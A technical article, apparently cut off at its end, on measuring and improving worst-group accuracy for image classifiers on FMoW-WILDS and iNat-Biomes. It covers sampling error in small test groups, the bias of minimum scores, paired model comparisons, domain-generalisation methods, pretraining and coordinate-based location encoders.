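Africa supplies 2% of the training images in FMoW-WILDS, and flooded grasslands supply 69 of the 21,784 test images in iNat-Biomes. Having few training images from a group can make a model less accurate on it, which can lower the worst-group score. Having few test images can also lower the score, even when the model is no worse on that group, because its accuracy is harder to measure.

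### The weight of a small group in training

ERM weights each group by its share of the training images. On FMoW-WILDS, with 1,582 African images out of 76,863, this gives

average loss = 0.021 · R_Africa + 0.979 · R_elsewhere

Suppose a change to the model's parameters would lower the African loss by 0.50 and raise the loss elsewhere by 0.012. The average loss would rise by about 0.001, because the loss elsewhere has about 48 times the weight of the African loss. ERM minimizes the average, so it would not make the change.

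Crasto and Rolf trained their network on FMoW-WILDS in random batches of 64 images, updating it after each batch. On average, a batch contains 1.3 African images, and about a quarter of batches contain none.

If one setting of the parameters minimises every group's loss, it also minimises any weighted average of those losses, so the group weights don't matter. A large network can come close to this on its training images because it has enough parameters to fit nearly all of them. Its errors on new African images then come from having too few African scenes in the training set, and giving the same 1,582 images more weight would not add any.

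Group size alone can explain little of the difference in accuracy between regions for the FMoW-WILDS baseline. Europe had 22 times as many training images as Africa, yet the network correctly classified 69.1% of the earlier African images and only 58.4% of the earlier European ones.

Group weights matter more when fitting one group better means fitting another worse. This can happen because a network with limited capacity can learn only so many features, and ERM favours those that help with the most images. It can also happen because the same feature points to different labels in different places. In a toy example, a model has one adjustable parameter θ, and its loss in group g is (θ − θ_g)². The best value of θ is 1 for Africa and 0 for the rest of the world. With a weight of 0.02 on Africa, ERM sets θ to 0.02, which gives a loss of 0.96 in Africa and 0.0004 elsewhere. The average loss is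 about 0.02, so it barely reflects the failure in Africa. A model with a separate parameter for each group would have zero loss.

*Chaos Is a LADDER* proves a similar result for classifiers. It considers a single predictor that adds a contribution from an image's content to one from the visual style of its domain. In such a sum, style can make a label more or less likely overall, but it can't change how content affects the label. So if the rule that connects content to label varies between domains, the predictor has excess error at least proportional to the variance of the rule across domains, however much data it learns from.

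Collecting equal numbers of images from each group would equalise the weights but not necessarily the errors. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) finds that, for two groups with weights λ and 1 − λ, part of the estimation error has opposite signs in the two groups and cancels out in the weighted total. With λ = 0.02, such a term could raise the small group's loss by 0.49 while lowering the large group's by 0.01. Equal samples don't solve this, because the inputs may be distributed differently in the two groups. A thousand images might cover the buildings of a small, uniform region well but those of a continent poorly.

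### The precision of a small group's score

A model's answer on a test image is either right (1) or wrong (0). If the probability of a right answer is p, the variance of a single result is p(1 − p). Averaging over n independent images divides the variance by n, and the standard error is its square root:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) recommends reporting a standard error with every test score. This treats the test items as a random sample from a much larger set of possible items. A range of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score then contains the true accuracy about 95% of the time. The table uses the baseline's accuracy for the FMoW-WILDS regions and an assumed accuracy of 70% for the biomes.

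| Group | Test images | Accuracy | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 8,024 | 55.7% | 0.6 | 54.6–56.8% |
| Africa | 2,593 | 32.3% | 0.9 | 30.5–34.1% |
| Oceania | 666 | 59.1% | 1.9 | 55.4–62.8% |
| Temperate broadleaf forests | 6,817 | 70% | 0.6 | 68.9–71.1% |
| Tundra | 151 | 70% | 3.7 | 62.7–77.3% |
| Flooded grasslands | 69 | 70% | 5.5 | 59.2–80.8% |

The low African score is clearly not due to chance in sampling. It is less certain that Oceania is the best region, because its 3.4-point lead over the Americas has a standard error of 2.0 points. The drops over time are also imprecise. If Africa and Oceania each have about 2% of the earlier test images, as in training, their earlier scores have standard errors of about 3 points. Africa's fall of 36.8 points could then be between about 31 and 43 points, and Oceania's fall of 10.8 points could be between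 about 4 and 18.

Crasto and Rolf report much smaller errors for many of their iNat-Biomes results, between 0.1 and 0.6 points for the worst biome. They trained each model three times with different random seeds, so these errors measure only the variation between training runs. All three runs are tested on the same 69 photographs of flooded grasslands. If those photographs are unusually hard, all three scores will be too low, and the spread between them will not show it.

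Miller splits the variance in language model scores into the same two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from randomness in the answers. Asking each question again reduces only the second part. Similarly, adding training runs does not reduce the error from a small test group. Hossain and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.00 over three runs for a group of 25 images, although the sampling error is probably around 7 points.

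Worst-group scores can also vary widely between runs. Crasto and Rolf gave one model biome labels in place of coordinates. Over three runs on iNat-Biomes, its average accuracy was 57.4% with a standard error of 0.2 points, while its worst-biome accuracy was 49.9% with a standard error of 4.7 points. A few other variants had standard errors of 7 to 10 points in the worst biome.

The formula for the standard error also assumes independent images, but FMoW-WILDS can include several images of one place. If a network mistakes a school for a hospital in March, it will probably do so again in June. With m images of every place and a correlation of ρ between results at the same place, the corrected standard error is

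SE_clustered = SE · √(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If each African place had three images, and results for images of the same place had a correlation of 0.5, Africa's standard error would rise from 0.9 to 1.3 points. Miller found that such corrections are substantial in practice. On MGSM, a test of 250 maths problems, each given in ten languages, the corrected standard error was 1.9 times the uncorrected one. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, it was three times as large. The coordinates in FMoW-WILDS would allow the same correction.

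For iNat-Biomes, the adjustment depends on whether a claim is about the same species or other species. The test set has about three photographs of each species, and results are likely to be similar across a species' photographs. The simple formula overestimates the error for new photographs of the same species, because the mix of species is fixed, but underestimates it for other species, because three photographs of one species provide little information about another.

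### Why the lowest score tends to be too low

The lowest measured accuracy is, on average, below the lowest true accuracy. Let p_g be the true accuracy in group g and Acc(g) the measured one. The minimum can never exceed any single Acc(g), so its expected value can't exceed any p_g:

E[min over g of Acc(g)] ≤ min over g of p_g

On average, the measured worst-group score equals the true one only if sampling error never changes which group scores lowest. Otherwise, the lowest score tends to come from a group whose test images happened to be unusually hard.

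Suppose a model had a true accuracy of 70% in all 14 biomes. Treating each biome's sampling error as normally distributed, with a size set by its number of test images, gives an expected minimum of about 64.8%. The worst-biome score would be 5 points too low, on average, for a model that works equally well everywhere. About 85% of the time, the lowest score would belong to one of the five biomes with fewer than 160 test images, which together hold under 3% of the test set. (The two test counts that look swapped make no difference here, because the calculation depends only on the list of sizes.)

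Most of this bias comes from the unequal sizes. If the same test images were spread evenly, each biome would have 1,556 images, and its measured accuracy would have a standard error of 1.2 points. The expected worst-biome score would then be only 2 points below the true accuracy.

Crasto and Rolf's ERM model scored 58.8% on average and 53.1% in the worst biome, a gap of 5.7 points. If its true accuracy were 58.8% in every biome, sampling error alone would produce an expected gap of about 5.6 points, so these two figures are not evidence that ERM works less well in some biomes than in others. There may still be real differences, but the tables don't name the worst biome. A 5.7-point gap would be convincing evidence of a difference in a tropical forest with 1,530 test images, but it could easily arise by chance in a flooded grassland with 69.

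The paper's best model on this dataset scored 75.1% on average and 71.8% in the worst biome, a smaller gap than chance would usually produce. The variant with a separate output layer for each biome scored 18 points below its average in its worst biome, a gap far larger than sampling error could plausibly explain.

On FMoW-WILDS, the baseline's worst-region score has practically no bias. Africa is more than 20 points below every other region, so no plausible sampling error could put another region last. The bias would matter if a better model brought the regions close together. If all five had the same true accuracy, the lowest measured accuracy would on average be a little over one point below it.

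The problem is not limited to minimums. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six common ways to summarise differences in accuracy between groups, including the gap between the best and worst group and the variance across groups. In simulations with 5,000 people split evenly into 5 to 150 groups, all six exaggerated the differences on average. For the variance across K groups they derived the size of the error:

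expected measured variance = true variance + (1/K) Σ_g SE_g²

The last term is the average squared standard error. It is about 7.5 for the 14 biomes at 70% accuracy, so even if a model were equally accurate on every biome, its measured accuracies would have a standard deviation of 2.7 points. For the five FMoW-WILDS regions, sampling error alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.1 points, and the measured standard deviation is 10.9.

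### What happens as groups multiply

In *Stylized Meta-Album*, Mussard, Gauffre and colleagues (2025) tested how the worst-group score changes with the number of groups. They used a neural network to redraw photographs in visual styles such as clouds or Chinese art. They then picked K classes and K styles, with K from 2 to 12, and treated each class-style combination as a group, giving 4 to 144 groups. In training, every class appeared mostly in one style, and its other groups kept only 5% to 20% of their images, but the test sets were balanced.

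On two of the eight datasets, textures and aircraft, worst-group accuracy fell to nearly zero as K grew, although average accuracy stayed fairly high. The following scores are for a method that trains on equal numbers of images from every group:

| Dataset | 4 groups | 16 groups | 64 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textures | 54.3% | 33.3% | 4.3% |
| Aircraft | 52.6% | 69.4% | 21.5% |
| Remote-sensing images | 67.0% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
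| Birds | 84.2% | 93.5% | 84.2% |

Mussard and colleagues explain part of the fall with a formula for the expected minimum of G groups that have the same mean μ and standard deviation σ:

E[min] ≈ μ − σ√(2 ln G)

This approximation assumes normally distributed scores and a very large number of groups. For 14 groups, it puts the expected minimum 2.3 standard deviations below the mean, while the exact figure is 1.7. Even so, adding more groups of the same kind can only lower the expected minimum.

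Sampling error can't explain the whole fall in worst-group accuracy on the texture dataset. The dataset has 2,400 original images in 20 classes, and 30% of them are used for testing, so a group has at most about 36 test images on average. If true accuracy were 70% in every group, the lowest of 64 such groups should score about 52%, not 4%. Some groups must therefore be much harder than others. The task also became harder because the number of classes rose from two to eight, which lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 12.5%. Splitting one model's test results into more and more groups, with the classes and training data fixed, would isolate the effect of the number of groups.

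Mussard and colleagues also found that as the number of styles (K) grew, ERM did about as well as methods designed to help weak groups. They suggest that greater diversity makes models rely less on misleading features, but this finding has a similar problem because the misleading feature also became less reliable as K grew. When the smaller groups keep 10% of their images, the main style accounts for 91% of a class's training images with two styles and only 48% with twelve. On the hardest datasets, scores near zero also limit how much the methods can differ.

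### Comparing two models on the same images

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard images, so much of the sampling error affects both scores alike. A paired comparison uses this by looking at the difference between the models on each image. Let b be the number of images that only model A gets right, and c the number that only model B gets right. Images that both get right or both get wrong contribute nothing, and

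difference = (b − c)/n

SE_paired = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Suppose two models each score around 32% on the 2,593 African test images. Model A alone is right on 156 images and model B alone on 104, so A leads by 2.0 points. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is 1.3 points, and the lead could easily be chance. The paired standard error is 0.62 points, less than a third of the lead.

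The gain depends on how strongly the two models' results correlate:

SE_paired² = SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 · SE_A · SE_B · correlation

With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference halves. Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one third for this case, but the paper's formula gives one half. Models with similar pretraining probably agree on most images, so the benefit should be large.

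Even with pairing, a comparison on a very small group is unreliable. Suppose two models disagree on six of the 69 images of flooded grasslands, and one model is right on five of them and the other on one. The lead is 5.8 points, and pairing lowers its standard error from 7.6 to 3.5. But six fair coin tosses would produce a split at least this uneven 22% of the time.

Averaging over repeated runs also helps. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that averaging repeated answers in a paired comparison halved the noise even on HumanEval, which has only 164 programming problems. The paper also notes that precision depends on which pair of models is compared, so a leaderboard can't in general give each model a single error bar that works for every comparison.

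Comparing two models on the same images is harder with worst-group scores because the models may do worst in different groups, so it is better to compare them within every group. Using the same images still helps when comparing worst-group scores, since an unlucky sample of tundra photographs lowers both models' tundra scores and the downward bias partly cancels. Worst-biome accuracy is therefore more useful for ranking models than for stating how well any of them works. Small differences are still unreliable. Crasto and Rolf report worst-biome accuracies of 71.1% and 70.7% for two versions of the same model, and telling these apart would require both versions' answers to every image.

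### Changing the groups

A minimum group size removes the noisiest scores. At 70% accuracy, a group needs 525 test images for a standard error of 2 points, and 2,100 for 1 point. Requiring 525 images in iNat-Biomes would remove flooded grasslands, boreal forests, tundra, mangroves and temperate grasslands. The lowest score among the remaining nine biomes would be expected to fall 1.8 points below the true accuracy, instead of 5.2. Lum and colleagues object that leaving out small groups can further marginalise those that already get little attention. Worst-group accuracy is supposed to protect these groups, so any benchmark with a minimum size should at least list the groups it leaves out.

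Merging small groups keeps all the images in the score. Combining the five smallest biomes would create a group of 619 images with a standard error of 1.8 points, but it would mix biomes that have little in common, such as tundra and mangroves. Merging also does not guarantee large groups. Hossain and colleagues used six merged groups and still had test groups of 25 and 14 images.

Adding test images would solve the problem properly but leave fewer for training. Flooded grasslands have 2,163 training images, and moving 456 of them to the test set would give the biome 525 test images. Tundra would need 374 more test images, almost half of its 762 training images. Cross-validation avoids this trade-off because it uses every image for both training and testing. On iNat-Biomes, it takes little compute because only the last layers need training. The extra test images would need the same species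 mix as the current test set, or the results would need reweighting to match it.

### Changing the summary

A percentile or an average of the lowest few groups depends less on one unlucky sample than the minimum does. With 14 equally large and equally accurate groups, the expected minimum is 1.7 standard errors below the true accuracy. The average of the lowest three is 1.3 below, and the third-lowest score, roughly the 20th percentile, is 0.9 below. Both measures are still biased and can hide a single failing group. On FMoW-WILDS, the third-lowest of the five regions has an ordinary accuracy of 55.6%, so reporting that score would leave out Africa.

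Averaging the scores of the lowest groups seems more useful for choosing between versions of a model than for reporting final results. Mussard and colleagues chose training settings by the average score of the three worst groups on validation data, then measured worst-group accuracy on the test set. With 64 groups, test scores were higher than when choosing by the single worst group on five of six datasets, and the average gain over all six was 4 points. The gains on birds and plants were 10 and 7 points, but those on aircraft and textures were within the margin of error. With 16 groups, the method helped on only three datasets.

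Another option is to report every group's score with a confidence interval. With 14 intervals, at least one is likely to miss its group's true score, so each interval needs to be wider. A standard correction divides the 5% error rate by 14. For flooded grasslands, which has only 69 images, this widens the interval from 11 to 16 points on either side.

Intervals for a minimum or a variance need more care. A common method, the bootstrap, draws new samples from the existing test images, with repeats allowed, and recalculates the score each time. But the original scores already contain sampling error, and resampling adds about the same amount again. Lum and colleagues simulated 100 groups with identical true accuracy and calculated 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance between them. The intervals never contained the true value of zero, even after the usual correction. After a second correction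 for the resampling error, over 99% of them did. When they applied this method to an income-prediction model, an apparent difference in the true positive rate across racial and age groups was no longer statistically clear.

**Pooled estimates.** Statisticians often deal with small groups by moving each group's score towards the overall average, and moving the least precise scores the most:

adjusted score = w · Acc(g) + (1 − w) · average, with w = τ²/(τ² + SE_g²)

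Here τ is the standard deviation of the true accuracies, which the corrected variance of Lum and colleagues can estimate. Suppose τ is 3 points, the average is 70% and a biome scores 58%. If the biome is flooded grasslands, with a standard error of 5.5 points, w is 0.23 and the adjusted score is 67%. If it is tropical moist forests, with a standard error of 1.2 points, w is 0.87 and the adjusted score is just under 60%. Adjusted scores are more accurate on average than raw ones, and their minimum is much less sensitive to noise. But the adjustment relies on the assumption that small groups resemble the rest. If a model really failed in flooded grasslands, the adjustment would hide most of the failure until someone collected more images.

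### Geographic bias scores without fixed groups

Some researchers measure whether errors cluster on the map instead of using fixed regions. *TorchSpatial* (2024) uses spatial self-information, the negative logarithm of the probability that a random arrangement would produce the observed pattern of good and bad results. A high score means location is a good predictor of whether the model will be right.

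Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoBS*, add scores that work as follows:

1. Draw a circle around a location, with a radius of about 320 km in their tests on fMoW and iNaturalist photographs.
2. Divide the circle into patches, which can be squares, rings or sectors.
3. Compare the share of right and wrong answers in each patch with the share in the whole circle, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ.
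4. Average the divergences, weighted by the number of images in each patch, and then combine the results from all the circles.

These scores can detect differences within a continent or biome, but they can give conflicting results. On the 2018 iNaturalist photographs, adding the Space2Vec location encoder raised accuracy from 60.2% to 73.5%. The self-information score rose from 171 to 255, which suggests more geographic bias, but the score based on squares fell from 2.12 to 1.67, which suggests less.

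Square-based scores also measure only how uneven the results are. On a version of fMoW that uses Sentinel satellite images, the general-purpose model GPT-4o was right 5.7% of the time and had a square-based score of 3.8. CROMA, a specialised satellite model, was right 52.7% of the time and scored 61.5. GPT-4o is much less biased by this measure, but it is wrong too often to be useful.

Small patches bring back the problem of small groups. Wang and colleagues chose settings that give every circle at least 100 images and at least two patches with more than ten images each. At 70% accuracy, an estimate from ten images has a standard error of 14 percentage points. For right-or-wrong results, chance alone adds roughly 1/(2n) to the expected divergence of a patch with n images, so finer patches raise the score even if the model is equally accurate everywhere. This undermines comparisons between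 datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that the 2018 iNaturalist data may be more balanced than fMoW because its scores are lower, but they used squares about 160 km wide for iNaturalist and 64 km wide for fMoW. They also leave out circles where every answer is right or every answer is wrong, so a circle where the model fails completely would not count towards the score.

*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) made three corrections to the published code for the patch-based scores, including one to how it assigns images to neighbourhoods. If the scores in *GeoBS* came from the same code, they may need recalculating. The newer paper also subtracts the score of randomly shuffled results, which is a sensible way to remove the part that chance would produce. However, it uses the same single shuffle for every model, and an average over many shuffles would be less noisy.

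## What raises the scores

Worst-region accuracy on FMoW-WILDS rose from 32.3% in the first WILDS results to 55.8% in Crasto and Rolf's 2025 results. Training methods designed for distribution shift did not help at first. The largest gain came from using a bigger network pretrained on far more images, and the next largest came from giving the model each image's coordinates.

### Training objectives that use domain labels

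Koh and colleagues tested three alternatives to ERM, all of which use domain labels during training. The first, Group DRO (short for distributionally robust optimisation), replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group:

θ_GroupDRO = argmin over θ of max over g of R_g(θ)

The algorithm gives each group a weight and, after each batch, multiplies it by exp(η · loss), where loss is the group's loss and η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to add up to one and updates the network on the weighted loss. If two groups have steady losses of 2 and 1 and η is 0.1, the harder group's weight relative to the easier group's grows 2.7-fold in ten updates.

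Sagawa and colleagues, who developed group DRO, found that it does little for a large network under ordinary training, because the loss on the training images is already close to zero in every group. It helped only with unusually strong regularisation, such as a heavy penalty on large parameters or stopping training early.

Group DRO has a further problem on FMoW-WILDS because it gives more weight to groups with higher training loss, and the ERM baseline was more accurate on Africa than on Europe in the training period. If training loss was also lower on Africa, Group DRO with regions as its groups would shift weight from Africa to Europe.

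Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for features that support the same prediction rule in every domain. Its usual form adds a penalty to each domain's loss:

Σ_d [R_d(f) + λ · (∂R_d(s·f)/∂s at s = 1)²]

Here f is the network's output, s is a number that multiplies it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the network is overconfident on Asian images, a smaller s would lower the loss on those images, so the derivative is not zero and the penalty is positive. The penalty is zero only if rescaling the output would not lower the loss in any domain. IRM therefore targets features whose relation to the label changes between domains. Cai and colleagues attributed almost none of the FMoW-WILDS drop to such a change, at least among images that resemble the training data, so IRM may be correcting a minor problem.

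CORAL, or correlation alignment, makes the features themselves look alike across domains. It adds a penalty for differences between the covariance matrices C_d, which describe how the features vary together in each domain:

average loss + λ · Σ over pairs d, d′ of ‖C_d − C_d′‖²

Some versions of CORAL also match the average features. Alignment can reduce accuracy when some categories are more common in one region than another. Suppose single-unit homes make up 30% of the images in one region and 10% in another. If the features had the same distribution in both regions, the network would predict "single-unit home" equally often in each, and its error rates in the two regions would add up to at least 20 percentage points. CORAL matches only some statistics of the features, so it doesn't necessarily cause this much error, but it pushes in that direction.

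With the DenseNet baseline, ERM had a worst-region accuracy of 32.3% on FMoW-WILDS, compared with 31.7% for CORAL, 30.8% for Group DRO and 30.0% for IRM. The largest gap, between ERM and IRM, is about 60 of the 2,593 African test images. These results give no reason to prefer the other three methods to ERM, but they don't show that those methods do harm.

This fitted an earlier finding. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared nine algorithms on seven datasets, with the same networks and the same rules for choosing settings, and found that carefully implemented ERM matched or beat the specialised methods. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a domain generalisation method is incomplete without a rule for choosing between versions of a model. A researcher who chooses by looking at the test domain relies on information a user would not have.

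*Gradient Matching for Domain Generalization* (2021) presents Fish, a training method that favours updates that lower the loss in several domains at once. On FMoW-WILDS, Fish had the highest worst-region accuracy in the paper's comparison, but empirical risk minimization (ERM) had the highest average accuracy. Fish started from a network already trained with ERM, so it was more an addition to ERM than a replacement.

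Fish also used much narrower domains, one for each of the 80 combinations of 16 years and five regions. Only 11 of those years fall in the training period, so Africa's 1,582 training images average about 144 per year, spread over 62 categories. Narrow domains give a method more domains to compare, but less evidence about the prediction rule in each.

### Unlabelled images and different kinds of shift

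Researchers then tried to use unlabelled images, which are much cheaper than labelled ones. In 2021, WILDS 2.0 extended the benchmark by adding unlabelled data to eight of its ten datasets, including FMoW-WILDS. Its creators tested methods that align features across domains, methods that first learn from images without labels, and self-training, in which a network labels new images itself and then learns from those labels. These methods had limited success overall.

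Low starting accuracy is an obstacle for self-training. A network that is right about 32% of the time on recent African images would mislabel about 680 of every 1,000. Keeping only the most confident labels reduces mistakes, but it also tends to select images that resemble those the network was trained on.

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared 20 algorithms on 12 datasets and separated several kinds of subpopulation shift. The algorithms helped mainly with misleading correlations and rare classes. They did little when one value of an attribute, such as a region, was rare or missing in training. This is consistent with the early results on FMoW-WILDS, where the scarcity of African images is a large part of the problem. It also suggests that methods for rare classes are worth trying on iNat-Biomes, where the main change is from a long-tailed mix of species to an even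 one.

### The effect of pre-training

Crasto and Rolf replaced DenseNet-121 with CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 428 million parameters, over 50 times as many. CLIP's pre-training used 400 million captioned images instead of ImageNet's 1.3 million labelled photographs. They then trained the network for five passes over the FMoW-WILDS training set and kept the version with the lowest validation loss. The table compares the results on the later test images.

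| Model and training | Average accuracy | Worst region | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, ERM | 53.0% | 32.3% | 20.7 |
| DenseNet-121, ERM with later images in training | 57.4% | 48.6% | 8.8 |
| CLIP, ERM | 67.1% | 47.6% | 19.5 |
| CLIP, best method with region labels only | 66.9% | 50.4% | 16.5 |
| CLIP, best method with coordinates | 66.6% | 55.8% | 10.8 |

Switching the network to CLIP raised worst-region accuracy by 15.3 points and average accuracy by 14.1, so the gap between them narrowed by only 1.2 points. The best method with coordinates then raised worst-region accuracy by another 8.2 points, which nearly halved the gap, while average accuracy stayed almost the same.

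This comparison doesn't show how much of the 15.3 points comes from pre-training, because the two networks also differ in size, design and training settings. Training the same large network once from scratch and once from ImageNet weights would separate these factors.

The older methods look slightly better on the new network. Worst-region accuracy was 48.4% with IRM, 49.4% with CORAL and 50.0% with Group DRO, against 47.6% with ERM. Each of these gains is less than twice its standard error over three training runs, and each method lost about two points of average accuracy. On PovertyMap-WILDS, all three did worse than ERM. Their correlations in the worse of the urban and rural groups were between 0.39 and 0.41, compared with 0.45 for ERM.

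A model can score higher without being more robust. Effective robustness is the difference between a model's OOD accuracy and the OOD accuracy expected from other models with the same ID accuracy. Miller and colleagues found that pre-training on ImageNet raised both ID and OOD accuracy on FMoW-WILDS but did not change the relation between them, so effective robustness did not improve. On iWildCam, the camera-trap dataset, ImageNet pre-training did improve effective robustness. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's varied viewpoints help a model handle new camera angles, whereas satellite images are always taken from above.

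Ramanujan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness*, examined which properties of the pre-training data produce the gain on iWildCam. The number of images mattered most:

- Pre-training on 25,000 images, about a fifth of the size of the iWildCam training set, already gave a clear improvement over training from scratch, but 5,000 images gave almost none.
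- With the total fixed, four times as many classes had the same effect as four times as many images per class.
- Pre-training on inanimate objects gave about the same effective robustness as pre-training on animals, although iWildCam contains only animals.
- ImageNet and iNaturalist photographs worked about equally well in equal numbers, while computer-generated fractals were much less effective.

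These findings are evidence against choosing pre-training images mainly because they resemble the task. The findings may not apply to FMoW-WILDS, because ImageNet pre-training did not produce the same kind of gain there.

### Adding coordinates

ERM, IRM and CORAL ignore an image's location when predicting, whereas Crasto and Rolf's method takes its coordinates as an input. Unlike region labels, coordinates preserve differences within a region and similarities across its border.

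1. A location encoder turns latitude φ and longitude λ into a vector of 256 numbers. The simpler of the two main encoders, WRAP, starts from sin φ, cos φ, sin λ and cos λ and passes them through a small neural network. The sines and cosines ensure that longitudes of 179° and −179°, which are close together on the globe, have similar values. The other encoder, GeoCLIP, comes with features learned from pairs of Flickr photographs and locations. Crasto and Rolf keep those features fixed and train a small network on top.
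2. An extra output layer predicts the image's domain, such as its continent or biome, from the location vector. The total loss is the ordinary loss on the image label plus α times the loss on the domain label, with α = 0.2. This encourages the encoder to give similar vectors to places in the same domain. Crasto and Rolf discard the extra layer after training, so the finished model needs coordinates but no domain label.
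3. A fusion step combines the location vector ℓ with the image features g to predict the label.

They tried four kinds of fusion. Concatenation places the two vectors side by side and feeds them to one output layer. Geo Priors multiplies a score from the image by a score from the location. FiLM uses the location to stretch and shift each image feature:

prediction = h(γ(ℓ) ⊙ g + β(ℓ))

where γ, β and h are single layers and ⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. A feature that detects metal roofs could then count for more in one place than in another.

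The fourth, D³G, trains a separate output layer h_j for every domain and blends their predictions:

prediction = Σ_j w_j(ℓ) · h_j(g)

For an image from Tunisia, D³G might blend its output layers with weights of 0.6 for Africa, 0.3 for Europe and 0.1 for Asia. During training, one part of the loss measures the error of the output layer for the image's own domain. Another part measures the error of a blend of the other domains' layers, so that each layer also learns from related places. The original D³G calculated the weights from domain metadata, and Crasto and Rolf changed it to use coordinates.

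The next table shows their main results. The last three rows use GeoCLIP with the domain-prediction loss, and the row above them uses GeoCLIP without it.

| Method | FMoW-WILDS, average / worst | PovertyMap-WILDS, overall / worst r | iNat-Biomes, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 67.1 / 47.6% | 0.78 / 0.45 | 58.8 / 53.1% |
| D³G with domain labels | 66.9 / 50.4% | 0.76 / 0.37 | 63.4 / 52.3% |
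| Concatenation, no domain prediction | 66.0 / 52.8% | 0.80 / 0.53 | 74.6 / 70.7% |
| Concatenation | 66.2 / 52.0% | 0.80 / 0.54 | 73.6 / 71.1% |
| FiLM | 66.9 / 51.7% | 0.82 / 0.57 | 53.1 / 49.8% |
| D³G with coordinates | 66.6 / 55.8% | 0.79 / 0.46 | 60.7 / 55.1% |

When Crasto and Rolf checked the public WILDS leaderboards on 14 November 2025, the top scores were 51.8% for FMoW-WILDS and 0.53 for PovertyMap-WILDS. Their best results were 4.0 points higher on FMoW-WILDS and 0.04 higher on PovertyMap-WILDS.

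The 55.8% is the highest worst-region score among eight versions of the method tested on FMoW-WILDS, and it is somewhat too optimistic because it was picked after the test scores were known. The average across the eight, 51.7%, is a better estimate of what an arbitrary version would achieve. Still, D³G seems to suit the dataset, because all four versions that use coordinates scored between 53.1% and 55.8%, with either encoder and with or without domain prediction.

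Most of the improvement comes from the coordinates. The domain-prediction loss helps less, and less reliably. Adding it to D³G with GeoCLIP on FMoW-WILDS raised worst-region accuracy from 54.0% to 55.8% but lowered average accuracy from 70.0% to 66.6%. With WRAP, it lowered worst-region accuracy by about a percentage point. On PovertyMap-WILDS, the record correlation of 0.57 was the same with or without the loss.

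The best value of α also depends on the encoder. On iNat-Biomes, higher values helped encoders trained from scratch and harmed pretrained ones, which probably already place similar locations near each other. Crasto and Rolf chose 0.2, the highest of the four values they tried, so an even higher value might suit the simpler encoders.

D³G is the best fusion method on FMoW-WILDS, but on iNat-Biomes it is 16 points behind concatenation in the worst group. Crasto and Rolf leave the reason to future work, but one likely explanation is the number of classes. The African output layer on FMoW-WILDS has 1,582 training images for 62 categories, or about 26 per category. The tundra layer on iNat-Biomes has 762 training images for 8,142 species, so most species have no tundra images, and the layer can learn about them only through the blend with other layers.

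D³G with coordinates also has about 244 million parameters on iNat-Biomes, nearly all in its 14 output layers, compared with 29 million for concatenation. A version that shares most of each output layer between biomes, with a small adjustment for each biome, would test this explanation.

The results for FiLM on iNat-Biomes suggest that the encoder matters as well as the fusion method. FiLM's worst-biome accuracy was 49.8% with GeoCLIP but 64.3% with SatCLIP, an encoder pretrained on satellite images. This is a reason to choose the encoder and fusion method together, using validation data from the task at hand.

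### Robustness or extra information

A model given coordinates has information that an image-only model lacks, so a higher score does not necessarily mean that it handles shifts better. On iNat-Biomes, where species ranges make location a strong clue to the label, concatenating WRAP's vector with the image features, without domain prediction, raised worst-biome accuracy from 53.1% to 68.4%. Average accuracy rose almost as much, from 58.8% to 71.7%, as one would expect if the vector added information about the label.

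Biome labels alone were far less useful than coordinates. Crasto and Rolf's concatenation model scored 71.1% in its worst biome when given coordinates and 49.9% when given biome labels. Swapped grassland labels could explain part of this difference, but the rest is consistent with the model using coordinates to learn where particular species occur.

On FMoW-WILDS, by contrast, D³G with coordinates raised worst-region accuracy by 8.2 points over ERM, while average accuracy fell by 0.5. If Africa was the worst region for both models, D³G classified about 213 more African images correctly than ERM did and about 320 fewer images from everywhere else, a loss of 1.7 points outside Africa. The coordinates seem to have helped the model apply a different rule in Africa, with a small loss of accuracy elsewhere, which is much closer to robustness in the usual sense than making the task easier overall.

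The results on PovertyMap-WILDS are harder to interpret because the test countries do not appear in training. The overall correlation rose from 0.78 to 0.82, and the worse of the urban and rural correlations rose from 0.45 to 0.57. GeoCLIP's pre-training on Flickr photographs could have supplied information about the test countries. But with the same fusion method, an encoder that started from random Fourier features and had no pre-training on photographs reached 0.56 on the second measure. Most of the gain must therefore have another source, perhaps the wealth of places just across the border.

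Some features that vary with location also help a model make predictions in new places, so discarding them all would be a mistake. In a related study of camera traps, *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) point out that the background of a picture varies from camera to camera but also indicates the habitat, which helps to predict the species even at a new camera. During training, they randomise only the misleading parts of the background and preserve the useful ones. Coordinates also carry both kinds of information. Knowing that a region is dry may remain useful in a new country, but knowing which valley had schools in the training images will not.

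For a user, whether coordinates will be available and reliable matters more than whether the gain is called robustness. Satellite images almost always come with coordinates, so there is little reason to withhold them from the model. Comparisons between methods need care, because location-aware and image-only models perform different tasks. D³G's advantage on FMoW-WILDS shrinks from 8.2 points to 3.0 when the baseline also uses location, through concatenation with the same GeoCLIP encoder.

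Researchers could test how precisely the model uses location by giving each African test image the coordinates of another African test image and scoring the model again. If accuracy stayed at about 56%, the model would mainly be using the continent. If it fell sharply, the model would be relying on more local patterns, which are less likely to hold in places without training data.

### LADDER and weighting by visual style

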